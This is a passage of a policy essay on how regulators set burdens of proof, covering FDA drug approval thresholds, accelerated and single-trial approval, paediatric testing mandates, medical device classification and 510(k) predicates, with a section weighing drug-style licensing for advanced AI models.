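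The numbers depend heavily on an assumption that half of the drugs tested work. If only 1 in 10 worked, the same formula would treat pancreatic cancer like a disease with a severity of about 0.08. The nearest match among the rarer diseases in the 2015 version, a viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07, has a best threshold of 4.5%. The model also assumes that the supply of useless drugs is fixed. If a useless drug had a 28% chance of passing, it would be worth testing whenever approval earned more than about 3.6 times the cost of the trial, so a standard that lenient would attract more useless drugs. These two objections probably rule out a threshold near 28%, but they don't defeat the argument for being more lenient with deadlier diseases.

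### Accelerated approval: proof after sale

The FDA also eases its requirements for drugs that treat deadly diseases through accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. A maker may sell a drug after showing an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better, and if those trials fail, the agency can withdraw the approval. The maker still carries the burden of proof but can meet part of it after the drug is on sale.

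A substitute measure sometimes correctly predicts that a drug will help patients. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, point out that national cancer statistics later showed a dramatic fall in deaths as doctors adopted the drug. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, but in 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. The maker contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

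In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had a trial past its planned completion date. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had full approval, 10 were off the market and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of the 46, so at least 9 of the 29 had received full approval without a clinical benefit shown in those trials.

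Before approval, every month of delay costs the maker sales. Afterwards the maker is already selling the drug, and a failed confirmatory trial can end those sales, so it has much less reason to hurry. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo instead of a drug they can get from their doctor. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Makers must now report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails or never finishes.

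### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful late-stage trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory findings on how the drug works or results from a related disease. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the agency's most senior officials, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the new default.

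Prasad and Makary write that a useless drug passes one trial by luck 250 times in 10,000 but passes two only about 6 times, since 2.5% of 2.5% is about 0.06%. They argue, however, that developers today seldom test useless substances at random, because developers understand how a drug acts in the body and can measure its effects along the way. They add that two badly designed trials may provide less evidence than one good trial. A single trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

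How much the second trial matters depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose 1 in 10 does, and each trial passes 80% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. About 22% of the drugs that pass one trial would then be useless, compared with 1% of those that pass two. But requiring two trials would also reject 36% of the working drugs, compared with 20% for a single trial. If half of the drugs worked, only 3% of those passing one trial would be useless, and the second trial would be harder to justify. Confirmatory evidence therefore has to be stronger when the early science is weak. The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 takes a similar view. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft accepts that a result weaker than the usual 2.5% threshold may sometimes be enough, and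 warns that the threshold may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work.

Relying on a single trial also raises the risk that an accident leaves the maker without usable data. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* assumes a 4% chance that a supply problem, such as a broken cold chain, ruins a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both sets of data would be only 0.16%.

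Prasad and Makary expected the new default to change behaviour, even though the law already allowed single trials, because defaults anchor people and institutions. But practice had already changed considerably without it. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one, and that industry paid for a growing share of the studies. A formal default may matter less than how readily officials grant exceptions to it.

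The new default may not last, either. Prasad and Makary announced it in a two-page journal article, and both had left the agency by June. Successors can easily reverse a policy made without formal procedures, as Turow (2026) notes in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress that some policies his predecessor had published in medical journals were not official. The June draft guidance gives the single-trial approach a firmer basis, but FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) labels it non-binding and "not for implementation". By December the agency had another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the result is exceptionally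 strong, but in September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

### Selling a drug as something else

A maker can avoid all of this if its product isn't legally a new drug. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell supplements without approval. To remove one as unsafe, the government must prove every element of its case. In 1997, the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant people took to lose weight. It didn't ban ephedra supplements until 2004, after reports of strokes, heart attacks and deaths.

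Whether a capsule counts as a supplement or a drug can depend on what the seller claims. A supplement may "help maintain healthy cholesterol", but a seller who claims that it treats high cholesterol is selling a drug. In the 1990s a company called Pharmanex sold red yeast rice as a supplement, although it contained the same compound as lovastatin, a prescription drug for lowering cholesterol. The FDA objected and won after several years in court, because the law bars companies from selling a substance as a supplement if the agency approved it as a drug first. That rule works well against relabelling because it depends on the capsule's contents, which a chemist can check, rather than on the seller's wording.

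Under a different exemption, pharmacies may mix, or "compound", a medicine for a particular patient without FDA approval, for example to leave out a dye that causes an allergy. During a shortage they may also copy approved drugs, and many sold copies of the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide until the FDA declared those shortages over in late 2024 and early 2025. Some sellers then continued with slightly different doses or an added vitamin, and called the product personalised. An unusual dose can help a patient who gets sick on the standard one, but a product isn't personalised if thousands of customers all receive the same dose.

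In July 2026 RAPS's *This Week at FDA* described reports that websites selling imitations of retatrutide, a weight-loss drug that Eli Lilly was still testing, were becoming easier for consumers to find. Sellers of such products often mark them "for research use only". The FDA decides whether something is a drug by its intended use, and it has warned companies that this label does not protect them when they promote a product to people who want to lose weight. A warning letter has limited effect on a website that can reopen under another name. These sellers mostly ignore the rule, so a better definition of "drug" would do little to stop them.

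### Licensing advanced AI like a drug

Several proposals would have governments license advanced AI models much as the FDA licenses drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It favours approval at set points in a model's development and use, with the burden of proof on the developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends that governments seriously consider an approval regime, after taking several preparatory steps.

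Drug law suggests one good reason to try an approval rule for AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an argument by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. The Drug Efficacy Study supports her argument, since it found that hundreds of products had sold for years without good evidence that they worked. AI developers have a weaker motive, because they can usually sell a product first and pay a fine later, and large firms can budget for fines. Under an approval rule, a developer would earn nothing from a product until it produced the evidence.

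The rule also needs something definite to approve. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines approval regulation as government licensing that depends on a required minimum of experiments. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify several ways a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms, and the risks may spread from one system or user to others.

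A tablet sold ten years from now will contain the same compound as the tablets in the trial, and a maker that changes the compound needs a new approval. An AI model and the tools connected to it may change after release. A regulator could approve one version with one set of tools, but it would then have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new application. Developers might put off security fixes if every change required one, and if they were allowed to decide for themselves, they could describe a major change as routine maintenance.

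A drug also has a defined use, which the maker states on the label and tests in the trial. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, so the FDA has never fully controlled use either. But a doctor still has to prescribe the drug, and it could plausibly treat only a limited number of diseases, whereas the same AI model may draft contracts and control a factory's machines.

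Drug trials measure outcomes people broadly agree on, such as survival after five years. Some AI products also have such outcomes. For example, an employer could randomly assign applications to a hiring tool or to human recruiters, and compare how often each rejected people whom an expert panel judged qualified. But for a general-purpose model, the most serious harm might be a rare event that no trial of ordinary users would include. A control group also wouldn't help much if the harm fell on people outside the trial. A patient in a drug trial bears most of the risk, but if someone used a model to write malicious software, the victims could be people who had never used the model.

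AI Now Institute (2024) therefore finds the drug model most useful for specific applications and least useful for base models, whose possible harms regulators may be unable to list in advance. For base models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. It also suggests requiring developers to document their models so that others can evaluate products built on them. A regulator that licensed only applications would miss dangers that arise before anyone builds a product, such as theft of the model.

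Opponents of licensing raise the same objection as Peltzman, that useful products would arrive late or never. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could forfeit more benefit than delaying a drug, because so many industries would use it, and that large companies could survive the wait more easily than start-ups. But a model that many industries use can also do damage in all of them. The argument about start-ups is stronger, as the effect of trial costs on work on rare diseases suggests.

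The United States may already have part of such a system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that a White House executive order on frontier AI might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. It described models that developers had held back over safety concerns and later released, but nobody outside the companies knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. By that account, the developers had a burden of proof without a known standard of proof. A drug company can meet with the FDA before its final trial to discuss what result would be convincing. Without a similar standard, an AI developer can't tell which tests to run, and the public can't tell whether a later release followed from better evidence or a change of mind.

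## Testing medicines in children: required unless waived

The FDA approves a drug on evidence from the patients its maker chose to test, and for most of the twentieth century those patients were adults. Doctors also gave many of these drugs to children. According to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, only about 20% of the drugs prescribed for children had been tested in children and approved by the FDA for that use. For the rest, doctors had to work out a child's dose from the adult one. But children can absorb and break down a drug differently, so a scaled-down dose may do nothing or may poison them. Companies had little reason to test these drugs in children, since such trials are difficult and the drugs were already selling.

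American law now presumes that a company should test a new drug in children too, and a company that doesn't want to must ask for a waiver. Researchers have more than twenty years of evidence on how companies respond.

### From a request to a duty

*Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products* describes how the FDA began in 1994 by requiring drug makers to include information about treating children on a drug's label (the official prescribing instructions) if such information was available. The rule did not require new trials. In 1997, Congress added a reward, giving six more months of market exclusivity (protection from competing copies) to companies that carried out the paediatric studies the FDA requested. The extra months were worth far more on a best-selling drug than on an obscure one, so the reward was strongest where adult sales were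 largest, regardless of what children needed.

In 1998 the FDA issued a rule that required companies to study their products in children or risk being refused approval, as Arshagouni explains in *Federal Court Invalidates the FDA Pediatric Rule*. A doctors' association and two free-market groups sued, and in October 2002 a federal judge, Henry Kennedy, struck the rule down because Congress had not given the agency the power to make it. Kennedy accepted that the rule might be better policy than the reward Congress had enacted, but wrote that "the issue here is not the rule's wisdom", as quoted in CancerNetwork's *Federal Court Invalidates FDA's Pediatric Rule*.

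Two months later the Bush administration backed legislation to restore the duty, as KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule* reported. Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act in 2003 and made it permanent in 2012. Congress also kept the exclusivity reward, so a company can be required to run studies under one law and earn exclusivity under the other.

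### How the presumption works

Suppose a company wants to sell a new migraine drug to adults. Because the drug has a new active ingredient, the Act requires the company to assess the drug's safety, effectiveness and dosing in children with migraine. Under the US Code's *Research Into Pediatric Uses For Drugs and Biological Products*, a new use, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration for an existing drug would trigger the same requirement. Since 2012, companies have also had to agree a study plan with the FDA before applying for approval.

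The company can ask the FDA for a waiver, either for all children (for this purpose, anyone under 17) or for certain ages. The agency may grant one if the studies would be impossible or highly impracticable, or if the drug would probably be unsafe or ineffective in children. It may also grant one if the drug would offer children little benefit over existing treatments and few of them would take it. For the migraine drug, the FDA might waive studies in babies, who cannot describe a headache, and still require studies in schoolchildren.

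Impracticability is by far the most common reason for a waiver. Christiansen, De Bruin and Hallgreen (2022), in *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US*, examined drugs approved from 2010 to 2018 and found that the FDA gave this reason for 72 of 78 full waivers. Many of these waivers must have been right. A company with a drug for prostate cancer, for example, could not find enough boys with the disease in the whole country to run a trial.

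A deferral postpones the duty without removing it. The FDA may defer a study if it needs more safety data first, or if the drug is ready for adults before the company has finished testing it in children. Both reasons are sensible. It's safer to discover a drug's main side effects in adults, and adults with migraine shouldn't have to wait years for a children's trial. But deferral has become normal. Christiansen and colleagues found that the FDA had deferred at least part of the paediatric plan for 119 of the 134 uses for which it had agreed one.

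### What happened to the deferred studies

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 338 studies that the FDA required for 166 drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of these, 222 were due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 122, or 55%, but only 54 by the original deadline. The agency had extended the deadlines for 126, by an average of 2.9 years. On the original schedule, companies would have completed 92% of the studies within ten years of a drug's approval, but they completed about 60%, and in the remaining cases a child who was eight when the drug was approved became an adult before the study was finished.

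Companies completed 71% of the studies that mainly measured how children's bodies handle a drug, but only 47% of those that mainly tested whether the drug works. Doctors need both kinds of information, and testing whether a drug works usually takes a larger and longer trial.

The FDA can send and publish a noncompliance letter only after a company misses a study's final deadline. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, looked at 137 required studies for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 65 had fallen behind at some point, and the FDA had sent letters about 9. Some of the 65 had missed only an interim milestone, so they were not yet eligible for a letter. The letters seem to have had little effect. Companies later completed 2 of the 9 studies, and the other 7 were still late a median of 4.1 years after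 the letter. Until at least late 2025, the law also barred the FDA from fining companies for late paediatric studies, although the agency could fine them for neglecting required studies in adults.

A company may finish a study late without trying to evade the requirement. Few children have any given disease, and several companies may need the same children for their trials. Recruiting is also harder once a drug is on sale, as it is for the confirmatory trials that follow accelerated approval. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues note that companies more often finish required adult studies on time. The threat of fines might explain this, or the reason might only be that adults are much easier to recruit. The FDA's public records don't settle the matter, because the agency explains extensions with phrases such as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". The agency sometimes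 drops a required study altogether. In 2015 it approved rolapitant, a drug against nausea from chemotherapy, and required two paediatric studies. It modified them in 2019 and released the company from them in 2020, without a public explanation.

Deferral therefore has much of the effect of a waiver, but no one has to show that the grounds for a waiver exist. The maker of a drug already on sale to adults has the same weak incentive to hurry as the maker of a drug with accelerated approval. It has even less to fear from the result, because a failed trial in children would not end its sales to adults.

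The law has still produced a good deal of evidence. By 2018 the Act and the exclusivity reward had together led to new paediatric information on the labels of more than 700 products, according to FDA's *Clarification of Orphan Designation of Drugs and Biologics for Pediatric Subpopulations* (2018). McGonigle, Naci and colleagues counted 117 drugs with studies due by the end of 2024, of which 64 had gained new paediatric information on their labels. For 45 drugs, the change was an approval for use in children, which took 5.7 years on average. For 7, it was a statement that the drug lacked safety or benefit in children, which took 8.3 years. Companies have little to gain by reporting such findings quickly, but seven drugs are too few to show whether that explains the delay.

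### Who never had to test

Companies do not have to test many new drugs in children. AJMC's *Substantial Delays in Postapproval Pediatric Testing for New Drugs* (2024) reports on a review of 323 drugs approved from 2015 to 2021. About 38% were exempt because they treated rare diseases, and the FDA had waived testing for another 22%. Companies had met every paediatric requirement by the time of approval for only 10%. The remaining 30% reached the market with studies still to do.

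A waiver rests on a prediction about children that can be checked against later prescriptions. Liu, Savage and Tsacogianis (2026), in *Post-Approval Pediatric Use of Drugs Granted Waivers from Pediatric Testing*, looked up 291 waived drugs in a large database of commercial insurance claims. Doctors had prescribed 147 of them, about half, to children within three years of approval. The median for these 147 drugs was about one child every two months, too few for a trial. But the 20 most-used drugs had a median of 29 children a month, and one, an oestrogen cream, had about 600. These figures leave out children on public insurance. The FDA's predictions were probably right in most cases and badly wrong in a few. Liu and colleagues think some of these drugs have enough young users for a study after approval to be feasible, so the agency could review a waiver once prescriptions come in.

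### Making a common disease rare

The Pediatric Research Equity Act generally doesn't apply to a use with "orphan" status. Under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a drug can get this status if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Its maker then receives tax credits for trials and seven years of market exclusivity. The exemption has grown with orphan drugs' share of new approvals, which AJMC reports rose from 15% in 1999–2003 to almost half in 2015–2021. A company that uses the exemption for a truly rare disease hasn't relabelled anything to qualify for it.

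However, the exemption opened a way to relabel common diseases as rare. Before Congress passed any law to promote paediatric studies, the FDA began to grant orphan status to drugs for children with common diseases, if fewer than 200,000 children had the disease. Ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, is common overall but qualified because few children have it. The FDA hoped that the tax credits and exclusivity would encourage companies to run trials in those children.

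Under the 2003 Act, companies could use this incentive to avoid paediatric studies. The FDA interpreted the orphan exemption to mean that a company with orphan status for a drug in children did not have to study it in children when applying to sell it to adults with the same disease. Orphan status did not require a trial either, so a company could obtain it for children with colitis, win approval for adults with colitis, and never test the drug in a child.

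In December 2017 Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, said that some developers had used the designation to avoid their obligations (Brennan 2017, *FDA Closes Loophole Companies Used to Skirt Pediatric Study Requirements*). The agency didn't say how many. Some companies with the designation had completed paediatric studies or planned to, so we can't conclude from the designation alone that a company was avoiding them.

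The FDA closed the route in July 2018 by announcing that it no longer expected to grant orphan status to drugs for the child patients of a common disease. A company can still obtain the status if the disease is rare among adults and children together, if the disease in children is really a different one (which the FDA judges by its cause, course, prognosis and resistance to treatment), or if the company shows that some property of the drug, such as its toxicity, makes it unsuitable for the remaining patients. Without that last condition, a company could make almost any common disease count as rare by dividing the patients finely enough. Companies that already had the status for child patients kept it.

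### From the disease to the molecule

Cancer drugs avoided the Act's requirements even more easily than other drugs. The Act required paediatric studies only for the disease named in the application, and the FDA waived them for breast, prostate and lung cancers because children almost never get these. When a cancer occurred in both adults and children, orphan status often exempted the drug. Friends of Cancer Research's *Assessing the Impact of the Research to Accelerate Cures and Equity* found that 103 of 137 applications for cancer drugs since 2013 had orphan status. Of the 78 adult cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2017, only 17 gained any paediatric information on their labels, according to *Pediatric Trials for Cancer Therapies With Targets Potentially Relevant to Pediatric Cancers* (2020).

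Many newer cancer drugs attack a particular molecule that helps a tumour grow, and the same molecule may drive quite different cancers in adults and children. In 2017 Congress made these shared molecules a trigger for required studies in children by passing the Research to Accelerate Cures and Equity (RACE) for Children Act. For applications from 18 August 2020, a company must study a new drug for an adult cancer in children if the drug targets a molecule that the FDA considers substantially relevant to the growth or progression of a childhood cancer. The US Government Accountability Office's *Efforts to Promote Pediatric Cancer Research* (2023) gives the example of a cervical cancer drug that might also work against a cancer in children. The company can't avoid the requirement by arguing that children don't get cervical cancer, or by obtaining orphan status.

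The FDA publishes lists of relevant and non-relevant targets, so a company can usually tell early whether the duty will apply. But a target's absence from the relevant list does not exempt the company, because the agency can still require a study.

The two triggers differ in how much the applicant controls. A company chooses which disease to name in its application, and it once could choose to seek orphan status for one age group. But it can't change a drug's molecular target by rewording the application, and a laboratory can check the target. Similarly, if a rule for hiring software covered only tools "marketed for hiring", a provider could avoid the rule by selling its scoring tool as "workforce analytics". A rule that covered any tool whose output ranks job applicants would be harder to avoid. It would also be harder to enforce than the RACE Act, because a drug binds to the same molecule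 in every hospital, while one employer may use a program to rank applicants and another may use it to plan shifts.

### What has changed since 2020

The new trigger covers drugs that the old one missed. In the first two years, companies agreed 32 plans with the FDA that included a paediatric study. The FDA (2024) told its cancer advisers that 25 of the 32 drugs would have been exempt or received a full waiver under the old rules.

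Even when companies plan a study, they usually ask to defer it. In a later count, the FDA had agreed to plans for 97 new drugs with a relevant target. For 42 of them, it had accepted that the company would seek a full waiver. The other 55 plans included a study, but 47 of those also included a request for deferral. That left 8 of the 97 drugs for which the company planned to report results when it applied for approval.

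Some of the waivers protect children from pointless trials. The FDA may grant one if a drug with the same mechanism has already failed in children, or if similar drugs are competing for the same few patients and the new one shows no sign of being better. A molecular trigger increases this competition because it covers every drug aimed at a popular target. Even a good trigger has limits, because a company that no longer benefits from relabelling can still argue that its study is unnecessary or should wait.

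*The RACE Act and Pediatric Trials of Adult Cancer Drugs* (Liu and Kesselheim, 2024) compared 40 drugs submitted before the trigger changed with 21 submitted afterwards, all with relevant targets. The earlier group had no required paediatric studies after approval, and the later group had 15. Trials in children also began sooner, a median of 2.8 years before approval instead of about two weeks after it. But the share of drugs tested in children did not rise, at 65% (26 of 40) before the change and 57% (12 of 21) afterwards.

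A difference of that size amounts to fewer than two drugs in the later group, which had also had less time for trials to start, so the comparison can't rule out a later increase. It suggests that researchers were already testing many of these drugs in children without a legal duty, and that so far the RACE Act has mainly made them start earlier. Starting earlier is useful for a child with cancer, who may not be able to wait three years. Nobody yet knows whether the Act has led to more effective treatments.

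### Europe, and the latest reforms

The European Union adopted its Paediatric Regulation in December 2006. A company must agree a "paediatric investigation plan" with the European Medicines Agency and carry it out before applying for approval, unless the agency waives or defers the work. The Regulation has no orphan exemption, and impracticability is not a ground for a waiver. The agency can also look beyond the use that the company proposes and ask for studies of another use within the same broad condition. Christiansen and colleagues counted what both systems required for new drugs approved from 2010 to 2018:

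| Uses at first approval | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| All approved uses | 371 | 285 |
| Exempt because of orphan status | 159 | 0 |
| Full waiver | 78 | 97 |
| Paediatric plan agreed | 134 | 188 |
| Plan deferred, at least in part | 119 | 185 |

In the United States, 36% of approved uses had a plan for testing the drug in children, compared with 66% in the EU. Differences in scientific judgement explain little of the gap, because the two agencies reached similar decisions in 83% of cases where both laws applied to the same use of the same drug. The American exemption for orphan drugs explains much more. The European agency considered 101 uses that were exempt in the United States and required a plan for 60 of them.

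Europe also makes exemption easy through the class waiver, which covers a whole group of drugs or diseases at once. A company whose product falls in the group doesn't have to argue its own case. Christiansen and colleagues counted 113 full waivers, including those for additional uses that the agency had considered, and 58 of them were class waivers. Class waivers save time when a disease occurs only in adults, but they have the same flaw as the old American trigger for cancer drugs. Crizotinib treats lung cancer by blocking a protein called ALK, which also drives some childhood cancers. Its maker did not have to develop it for children in Europe because of a class waiver, according to *Gap between pediatric and adult approvals of molecular targeted drugs*.

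Broader duties haven't made European companies finish their trials quickly either. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that by November 2017 companies had completed 124 of 326 paediatric trials, or 38%, and all the planned clinical studies for only 21 of 122 medicines. Many of the trials were not yet due, so these figures are weaker evidence of lateness than the American ones.

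A 2023 proposal to revise the European rules would bring them closer to the RACE Act. A company with a drug for an adult disease would still have to study it in children if the drug's mechanism suggested that it could work against a different childhood disease. The proposal would apply this requirement to diseases other than cancer as well.

The United States expanded its requirement to study cancer drugs in children on 3 February 2026, when the President signed an appropriations act that included provisions of the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act. Doctors usually treat childhood cancer with several drugs together, but the RACE Act dealt with new drugs one at a time. The FDA can now also require companies to study combinations. The Senate HELP Committee's *S. 932, Give Kids a Chance Act of 2025* describes these as a new drug combined with either a standard treatment for a childhood cancer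 or an approved adult cancer drug aimed at a relevant target.

The 2026 act also revived a reward for developing drugs for rare childhood diseases (Shehan and Porco, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*). A company that wins approval for such a drug can again receive a voucher for faster FDA review of another product, and it may sell the voucher. The reward is available even for diseases that no testing duty can address. Some childhood cancers, for example, have molecular features that no adult cancer shares, and companies are developing no adult drug for them that the RACE Act could cover.

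The *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed in December 2025, also dealt with late studies. One section is about making sure that companies complete required paediatric studies, and another is about an FDA report on enforcement. A wider trigger does not get companies to finish the 100 studies in McGonigle, Naci and colleagues' sample that were due by the end of 2024 but had not been completed.

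## Medical devices: new types start in the highest class

American law requires the maker of every new drug to prove that it works, but the proof required for a medical device depends on the device's class. As *Regulation of Neurological Devices and Neurointerventional Endovascular Approaches for Acute Ischemic Stroke* explains, most class I devices need no application to the FDA. Their makers follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality and reporting injuries. Makers of most class II devices must notify the FDA before selling them and may also have to meet "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. Most class III devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence from patients. According to *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization*, 99% of the devices the FDA reviews are in class II, which includes surgical gloves and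 knee replacements.

A new type of device starts in class III "regardless of the level of risk", according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021). Suppose a firm invents an adhesive strip that changes colour when a bandage needs replacing. The strip starts in the same class as a replacement heart valve if nobody sold such a strip before Congress set up the classes in 1976 and the FDA has not classified one since.

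Putting new types of device in the highest class makes sense if the concern is ignorance of their risks, because nobody has years of injury reports on them. But novelty is a poor sign of danger, and approval in class III is slow. The 23 devices that received FDA premarket approval in the first half of 2026 took almost 600 days on average, although MedTech Dive (2026) reported that a few very slow cases had raised the figure. Makers of harmless new devices therefore need a quicker way to leave class III.

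### Two ways out of class III

A maker can dispute either the presumption's conclusion or the fact that triggers it, which is that the device is a new type. Most dispute the fact. In a notification under section 510(k) of the Act, the maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the "predicate", and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker has the burden of proof, but it only has to prove this equivalence, and laboratory tests are often enough.

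A maker that acknowledges its device is new can file a De Novo request. It must list every probable risk to health that it knows or should know about, and match each one with a control, such as a bench test or a warning on the label. It must also show with scientific evidence that, under those controls, the probable benefit to health outweighs the probable harm. Some devices need a clinical trial to show this.

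FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives results for submissions from the fiscal year that ended in September 2024:

| | 510(k) | De Novo |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker has to show | The device is equivalent to one already on sale | A new type is safe and effective enough under class I or II controls |
| Submissions accepted for review | 3,462 | 72 |
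| Successful | 2,886 (83%) | 29 (40%) |
| Average time to a decision | 144 days | 248 days |

On both routes, about half the time passed while companies answered the FDA's questions, when the FDA's clock is stopped. The FDA refused only 18 of the 72 De Novo requests. Most of the other failures were requests that companies withdrew or stopped pursuing, probably in some cases because they lacked the evidence the FDA wanted. Companies with a good predicate normally use the 510(k) route, so the lower De Novo success rate doesn't show that the standard is too high.

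For every company that succeeded by showing that its new type of device was safe enough, about 100 succeeded by showing that their device was not a new type. This is partly appropriate, because most new products are variations on old ones. But the strict default also has little effect on a maker that can find a suitable predicate.

The De Novo route mattered even less at first. Congress created it in 1997, but a company could apply only after filing a 510(k) notification and having it rejected. *Beyond the 510(k)* gives this as one reason few companies applied in the first 15 years. By 2010 only 52 devices had reached the market this way, according to *Left to Their Own Devices*. In 2012 Congress let companies apply directly, and the FDA now grants about 30 requests a year.

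### What a granted request leaves behind

A successful De Novo request removes the presumption for a whole type of device. When the FDA grants one, it creates a class I or class II category for that type and publishes the controls that apply. Later makers can then use the first device as a predicate. If two companies have requests pending for the same type and the FDA grants one, it declines the other and expects that company to show that its device is equivalent to the first.

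The rules for a new category can also require evidence from later products. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The special controls for the new category require clinical performance data, so a competitor can claim equivalence to IDx-DR but cannot rely on the IDx-DR trial alone.

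Where the controls are weaker, the second company has a considerable advantage. The first company pays for the evidence and waits about eight months, while the second waits about five and may need to show only that its product is similar. A company with a new idea may therefore prefer to let another company go first, or to describe its product as an existing type.

A doubtful decision can also benefit later products. Neuronetics sells a machine that treats depression with magnetic pulses to the brain. After a randomised trial had a negative result and a 510(k) notification failed, the company requested De Novo clearance for a narrower group of patients, which it had identified by reanalysing the trial data. *Left to Their Own Devices* calls that analysis questionable. The criticism is fair, because a company that searches a failed trial for patients who did well will often find some by chance.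 The FDA granted the request in 2008, and other makers could then cite the machine as a predicate. A publicly funded trial later found that the treatment did help some patients, but the FDA did not have that result when it decided.

### Chains of equivalence

A device can be cleared as equivalent to one that was itself cleared as equivalent to another, and the chain may go back to a product sold before 1976 that nobody had to prove safe. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argues that gaps in evidence can pass down these chains, because each maker only has to compare its device with an earlier one.

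Small losses can also add up. Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 tumours, and a reviewer will accept a successor that finds up to 2 fewer. The fifth successor on sale could find only 80, although the reviewer would not have accepted it as equivalent to the first program. Makers usually try to improve their products, so a steady decline is unlikely, but a reviewer who compared each program only with its predecessor would not notice one.

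A recalled device can still serve as a predicate. The law excludes devices that the FDA or a court has removed from the market, but companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a mesh sling for urinary incontinence, because it was wearing through patients' tissue. By then another company had used ProteGen as a predicate for its own sling, and later slings relied on that one. This history shows that the original clearance rested on weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the later device was bad. Slings of the later design did well in trials and became a standard treatment, although some patients had serious complications.

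In 2011, after a review requested by the FDA, the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, because the legal test is mainly whether a device resembles an older one, its predicate. The institute recommended replacing the process but did not claim that the devices on sale were generally unsafe. The FDA replied that it was open to improvements but that the process should stay. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old and said it wanted makers to choose newer ones. In 2023 it issued draft advice to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems, but neither step changed the legal test.

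The FDA had a reasonable case for keeping the process. Comparing a new size of surgical glove with the old one is quicker than running a trial, and the reviewer probably learns as much. Requiring new proof for about 3,000 devices a year would also delay many harmless ones.

This defence is weaker for AI. Two gloves of the same material and thickness will behave alike, but two programs that use the same general technique to detect tumours on chest scans may miss tumours in different patients because they were trained on different hospitals' images. A reviewer can learn about the new program's mistakes only from tests of that program on scans from the kinds of patients it will be used for.

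### How AI-enabled devices reach the market

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), so the count is approximate and can leave out devices whose summaries do not mention AI.

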